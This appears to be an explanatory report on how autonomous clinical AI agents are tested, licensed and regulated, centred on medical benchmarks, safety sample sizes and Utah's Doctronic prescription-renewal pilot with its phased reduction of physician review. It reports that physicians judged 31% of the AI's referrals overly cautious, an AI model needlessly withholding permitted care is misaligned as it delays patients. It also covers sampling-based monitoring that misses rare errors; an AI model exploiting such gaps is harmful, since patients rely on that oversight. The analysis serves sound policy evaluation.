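Before large language models, Babylon Health ran an AI symptom checker that questioned patients and advised them how urgently to seek care, without supervision. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues note that its autonomy raised concerns about wrong diagnoses and harm, and that evaluations found its accuracy varied. Clinicians have checked the work of most later chatbots based on language models. This is sensible, but it means that nearly all the evidence from real patients is about supervised models.

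Agweyu and colleagues cite two other randomised trials from 2026, one of a chatbot that helps patients move from primary care to a specialist and one of a primary care chatbot designed with the local community. *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (Schaekermann and Chen, February 2026) announced a trial by Google and Included Health, an American online care provider. The trial is meant to recruit patients across the United States and compare Google's AI with standard practice, which the Boston study couldn't do. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* describes the trial as ongoing, and Google doesn't appear to have published any results.

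The trial could show whether real patients do better when an AI handles part of their care. Schaekermann and Chen don't specify in their announcement who will approve the AI's decisions. If a clinician signs every prescription, even an excellent result would be evidence only for supervised AI, not for autonomous treatment.

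## How autonomy should be tested and granted

A randomised trial of the whole sequence could take years, and at least one government has already had to decide without one. In January 2026, Utah let an AI system take part in renewing prescriptions and set out how doctors would gradually stop checking its work. Whether such a plan protects patients depends on what the tests measure and how many patients they include.

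### Five ways to score an agent

Suppose the 70-year-old woman with pneumonia has a severe penicillin allergy that nobody has recorded. An agent diagnoses pneumonia, doesn't ask about allergies and prescribes amoxicillin. Its score depends on the kind of test:

| What the test scores | Result for this agent |
|---|---|
| Final diagnosis | Full marks |
| Each step | Loses marks for the missing question |
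| Guideline adherence | Possibly full marks, since amoxicillin is the first choice for low-severity pneumonia and the record shows no allergy |
| Potential for harm | Fails, if the graders know about the allergy |
| Patient outcome | Depends on whether somebody notices before she takes the drug |

Final-answer scores are the easiest to collect and probably also the easiest to misread. Stanford Medicine (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers replaced the correct option in standard medical questions with "none of the other answers". The questions still required the same reasoning, but the accuracy of leading models fell sharply, in some cases by more than a third.

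Scoring each step shows where an agent goes wrong. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* lists nine benchmarks, including PhysicianBench, which has 100 tasks adapted from questions that primary care doctors sent to specialists. The tasks take 27 tool calls on average, and the benchmark's 670 checkpoints cover finding information, reasoning, carrying out orders and writing notes. But a checklist can penalise an expert who skips a question because an earlier answer has settled it.

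SCT-Bench, also on the list, tests whether a model revises its answers by a sensible amount when given new information. Each of its 750 questions adds a finding to a case and asks how much more or less likely a diagnosis or treatment choice has become. Scoring compares the model's answer with the spread of answers from an expert panel. Models that do very well on multiple-choice exams can do poorly on it. Knowledge scores are also an unreliable guide to safety, since results on NOHARM, the test of harmful advice, correlated only moderately with results on existing benchmarks.

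### Adherence as a minimum

AMIE and MIRA followed guidelines more closely than the physicians did, and Topol doubts that this is entirely good. Guidelines are for the vast majority of patients and leave out an individual patient's fears, past experiences and ability to pay. Topol adds that many recommendations are "eminence-based", meaning they rest on the opinions of prominent experts. An agent could follow those recommendations perfectly without practising evidence-based medicine.

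The strength of a recommendation is a guide to how often an agent should follow it. Suppose 95 of 100 well-informed patients would accept a strongly recommended treatment. An agent that always gives it goes against the wishes of five. If only 60 would accept a weakly recommended treatment, always giving it goes against the wishes of 40, but the agent still gets a perfect adherence score.

Guideline adherence is still useful as a minimum standard. Guidelines are public, so outsiders can check an agent's decisions against them without waiting for patient outcomes. Departures from guidelines also often have nothing to do with tailoring care to the patient. For example, the models Hager et al. tested sometimes left out surgery that a patient needed. A regulator could require agents to follow strong recommendations or explain why they didn't, and have clinicians judge the explanations. For weak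 recommendations, the regulator could check whether the agent asked what the patient wanted.

Meeting that minimum wouldn't make an agent safe. In the Kenyan study that Sivanathan and colleagues describe, the AI's advice almost always agreed with local guidelines, yet 7.8% of encounters included harmful advice.

### Better processes and healthier patients

Hospitals have decades of experience with measures that improve while patients stay just as ill. Ranji draws on that history and uses health researcher Avedis Donabedian's division of quality measures into structure, process and outcome. For an AI clinic, structure would include having a doctor on call when the agent hands over a case. Process covers what the agent does, such as asking about allergies, and outcome is what happens to the patient.

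Ranji argues that some process measures are strongly linked to outcomes, while hospitals adopted others on weak evidence. The time taken to reopen a blocked heart artery is probably a good measure, since longer delays are associated with more deaths. The quality of written notes may be a poor one, since it improved in the Kenyan trial without a clear fall in treatment failure. Process measures can also miss things patients care about, such as trust.

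Researchers keep using process measures partly because errors are common and bad outcomes are rare. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups, a trial needs roughly this many patients in each:

*n* ≈ 16 × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *d*²

where *p* is the average rate across the groups and *d* is the difference between them. Detecting the drop in treatment errors at Penda's clinics, from about 57% to 49%, takes about 620 patients per group. Detecting a similar proportional drop in treatment failure, from 2.0% to 1.7%, takes about 32,000. The true numbers would be higher, because patients who see the same clinician tend to get similar care.

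Topol would ideally like a randomised trial comparing AI alone, clinicians alone and the two together on patient outcomes, but doesn't expect one soon because models are changing quickly and the trial would be hard to fund. AMIE's three-visit test took 19 months to reach print, and by then its model was obsolete. This problem would be even worse for a trial that follows patients for a year.

### Who marks the work, and which doctors to beat

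Doctors can't read every answer in a large test. HealthBench, for example, has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 marking criteria, and a developer may want to rerun it for each new model. Many researchers therefore have doctors write the criteria and a language model apply them. This can work well on average, as it did in Med Evidence Bench.

Finding rare dangerous errors is harder. Suppose an AI handles 10,000 conversations and makes a dangerous error in ten. A second model checks them all and flags 90% of the dangerous conversations and 5% of the safe ones, which comes to nine dangerous conversations and about 500 safe ones. Doctors then read about 509 conversations instead of 10,000, but one dangerous error gets through. More may get through if both models learned from similar data and tend to miss the same errors.

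The choice of physicians for comparison can matter as much as the choice of grader. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* describes MIRA's human comparison group as ten physicians in internal medicine, radiology and haemato-oncology (the treatment of blood and other cancers). The group included no emergency physicians, although every patient came from an emergency department. Internists treat many such patients, but radiologists seldom decide how to treat pneumonia.

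A fair comparison also depends on who would otherwise treat the patient. An AI could reasonably be allowed to work in a town with no doctor but not in a specialist's clinic, even if its test scores were the same in both places.

### How many patients a safety test needs

Even a well-designed test can include too few patients to show that an AI is safe. The calculation that called for about 30,000 cases to rule out a fatal mistake in one patient out of 10,000 has a simple general form. After *n* independent consultations without a serious harmful event, the highest rate that is still plausible, with 95% confidence, is about 3/*n*:

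| Consultations with no serious event | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3%, or about 1 in 34 |
| 250 | 1.2%, or about 1 in 84 |
| 1,250 | 0.24%, or about 1 in 420 |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |

The first row shows the Boston study of AMIE, which had 100 supervised chats. Even if no patient is seriously harmed in 100 chats, the true rate of serious harm could still be three patients in every 100, which would be unacceptable in most clinics.

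These figures assume that somebody notices every serious event. If follow-up catches only half of them, ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 6,000 consultations. Even if follow-up catches every event, a single one raises the number needed from about 3,000 to about 4,700. The patients also have to resemble those the AI will treat later. Three thousand safe renewals of blood pressure tablets would provide little evidence that the AI can renew antidepressants safely.

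The acceptable rate of harm from an AI depends on how often doctors cause the same kind of harm. If nobody has measured that, a regulator can set a maximum rate for the AI but can't tell whether patients would be safer with a doctor.

### Licensing an AI like a doctor

*A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (JAMA, 29 April 2026) proposes a licence for agents that make decisions about care "without per-case clinician review". Emanuel and Wachter, who disagree about whether AI should replace doctors, wrote it with Alon Bergman of the University of Pennsylvania.

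Bergman explained the stages in an interview with Penn LDI, the university's health economics institute, using the example of a rural clinic that has lost most of its doctors. The AI first takes the three-part United States Medical Licensing Examination and any relevant specialty exams, and must score at least as well as the median recent human candidate. It then works in the clinic under supervision, much as a newly qualified doctor does, until clinicians have reviewed a set number of its cases. If it does well enough, it gets a licence for a limited range of work in that setting. For example, it might take histories and recommend next steps, while a clinician would still have to prescribe. The licence lasts one or two years, and monitoring continues throughout.

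The exam stage would probably exclude very few current models, since OpenEvidence has already announced a perfect score. A regulator also learns less from an exam about a model than about a person, as Alaa and colleagues explain. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from the supervised period, and its value depends on the number of cases. If the clinicians reviewed 300 cases and found no serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be 1%.

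Software also changes more abruptly than doctors do. A developer can replace the model behind a licensed agent overnight, and the new one may have different faults. Annual renewal would come too late to catch them, so a licence would have to specify which changes require new testing.

Bergman and colleagues want Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by developers' fees, whose certificates would bind the states. States would still control matters such as supervision and enforcement. Hospitals and clinics would have to test each system on their own patients, because it may perform worse there than in the seller's tests. They cite the Epic Sepsis Model, an older program for predicting a life-threatening reaction to infection, as an example.

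The proposal builds on an earlier one in *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025). *Call gets louder to license medical GenAI like any human healthcare professional* (Pearson) describes a policy brief that would divide the work differently. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical products in the United States, could assess an AI once before it goes on sale, and state medical boards would oversee it afterwards. Developers would then not have to apply to 50 states.

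Some supporters of licensing seem more worried about doctors blocking competition. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for states, would license AI by role, from informational to autonomous, and by the seriousness of the condition. It also declares that regulation must not protect the economic interests of human "incumbents". But a rule that protects doctors' income may also protect patients, so regulators would still have to judge each rule by its effect on safety.

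### A test for superintelligence

A licence would certify that an AI is good enough for a particular job. Calling an AI medically superintelligent is a much bigger claim, presumably that it is better than the best doctors at most of medicine. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* says that recent comparisons with physicians show rapid progress but "do not establish safety or effectiveness in real patient care".

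The limitations it lists for those studies suggest that a convincing test would use raw notes and images instead of tidy written cases, reveal information gradually, and compare the AI with doctors both with and without AI help. It would also test the AI against specialists in their own fields, which a claim of superintelligence would require, rather than against the 20 or so primary care physicians in several of the studies.

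An AI does not need to pass such a test to renew prescriptions safely. Passing also would not show that it can safely work unsupervised, because a high average score can hide severe errors.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah's agreement with Doctronic, signed in October 2025, temporarily waives some state rules so the company can test an AI that renews prescriptions. A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label, and the software checks a national pharmacy database. The AI then asks whether the medicine is working and whether the patient has had any necessary blood tests. It also asks about side effects, allergies and other drugs. It can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, or refer the patient to a doctor. It can't change a dose, start a new drug or renew controlled substances such as opioids.

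The state has removed flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills, from the list of permitted drugs. The list still includes some drugs that can do serious harm, such as the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases:

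| Phase | Original size | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | A monthly sample of 5% to 10% |

The original plan allowed the AI to move to the next stage after 250 patients spread over about 190 drugs, an average of between one and two patients per drug. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now needs its own 250 renewals, and the Office has to approve the move. This is an improvement, but 250 renewals without serious harm would still leave a serious-harm rate of 1.2% plausible for that group.

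Phase 3 would be poor at finding rare errors. If the AI handled 1,000 renewals a month and made one dangerous mistake, a 10% sample would have a one in ten chance of including it. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check 10% of cases in phase 2, but the agreement requires doctors to review them all.

The latest published results cover the first five months, when physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew. Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026) calls the results "very reasonable" and cites a figure of 97%, which counts cases where at least one of two physicians agreed. But a second physician reviewed only the cases where the first had wanted more information, so the second review could only raise the AI's score. If second physicians had also reviewed the cases where the first agreed, and had objected at the same 9% rate, they would have questioned about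 eight more of every 100 recommendations.

The AI referred the other 28% of cases to a doctor, and physicians thought 31% of those referrals were overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That change would make the system more convenient, but the phase 1 results would then describe an older, more cautious version.

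About three months into the Doctronic pilot, Utah had received no reports of serious safety incidents. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* rates the known disagreements between the AI and doctors as posing at most a "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who tried to make the system misbehave found possible weaknesses. The Office acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefit yet, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases. It has since started an independent evaluation.

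In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter calling for the suspension of the pilot, which they had learned of only after it began. The American College of Physicians argued that a renewal request may be a chance to discover that a patient is getting worse. The state refused to stop because a doctor was still approving every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). That was a good answer for phase 1, but the board was mainly worried about what would follow. The board and the Office have since set up a joint working group.

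Utah has also approved pilots that go further. Nolla Health's AI can diagnose mild acne in adults and prescribe creams and gels. At first, two physicians must approve every prescription. The company can apply to move to review after the fact only if the AI's decisions match the physicians' at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases, and the AI never misses a condition that should have stopped it. A serious adverse event returns every case to physician review. This pilot comes closer than prescription renewal to the full sequence of diagnosis and treatment, but mistakes in treating mild acne seldom do lasting damage.

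### The FDA and the European Union

American states license doctors, while the FDA regulates medical devices, including some software. An AI that prescribes could fall under both. Doctronic treats its work as state-regulated medical practice. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (ABC News, 2026) reports that some experts think the work falls under the FDA's authority, and that the company wouldn't say whether it had asked the agency's permission. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

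The FDA's usual process suits narrower products. It has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools, mostly for well-defined tasks, according to Bressman and colleagues. It authorised 258 AI devices in 2025, most through routes that don't require new clinical trials, according to Stanford HAI, a research institute. Among the devices with clinical studies, only 2.4% had data from randomised trials. FDA authorisation alone may therefore not provide the evidence on patient outcomes that Ranji and Topol want.

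Congress could settle part of the dispute through the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill that would let AI prescribe without a human signature. Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and other states have introduced bills to license AI medical services.

Each EU country decides who may prescribe, but software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually counts as a medical device. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, most such software needs an independent assessment before sale. The AI Act adds requirements for AI that needs this assessment, including that it be designed so people can oversee it effectively. A system like Doctronic's would probably have to go through the medical device process before it treated anyone in the EU outside a study.

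### Who is liable

If a renewal harms a patient in Utah, the patient can still sue. The state has waived only its own power to discipline, and only while Doctronic keeps to the agreement. A licensed physician's name appears on every prescription, even when that physician has never seen the case. The agreement suggests whom a patient might pursue:

| Phase | Possible targets of a claim |
|---|---|
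| 1 | The physician who approved the renewal, and Doctronic |
| 2 | The physician named on the prescription, a reviewer who missed the error, and Doctronic |
| 3 | The physician named on the prescription, who may know nothing about the patient, and Doctronic |

Holding the physician responsible makes sense in phase 1, when they can refuse a renewal, but less sense by phase 3, when they may have contributed only their name. The agreement protects such a physician from state discipline but not from a lawsuit. The Office's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the licensing standards for responsible clinicians as "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with the protection from discipline.

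Michelle Mello told Marketplace in *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't worked out Doctronic's liability, mostly because nobody has asked them to. Doctronic says its malpractice policy covers its AI, and Utah now requires companies in its pilots to carry such insurance or set aside money for claims. Either one makes an injured patient more likely to be paid, whoever is at fault.

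Under the licensing framework, the hospital or clinic that uses the AI would carry much of the responsibility, because it can monitor how the system performs on its own patients and switch the system off. A physician who supervises the system in name only may be unable to do this. But the hospital or clinic can't inspect or repair the model, so the developer would need to share liability for faults that local testing couldn't have revealed.
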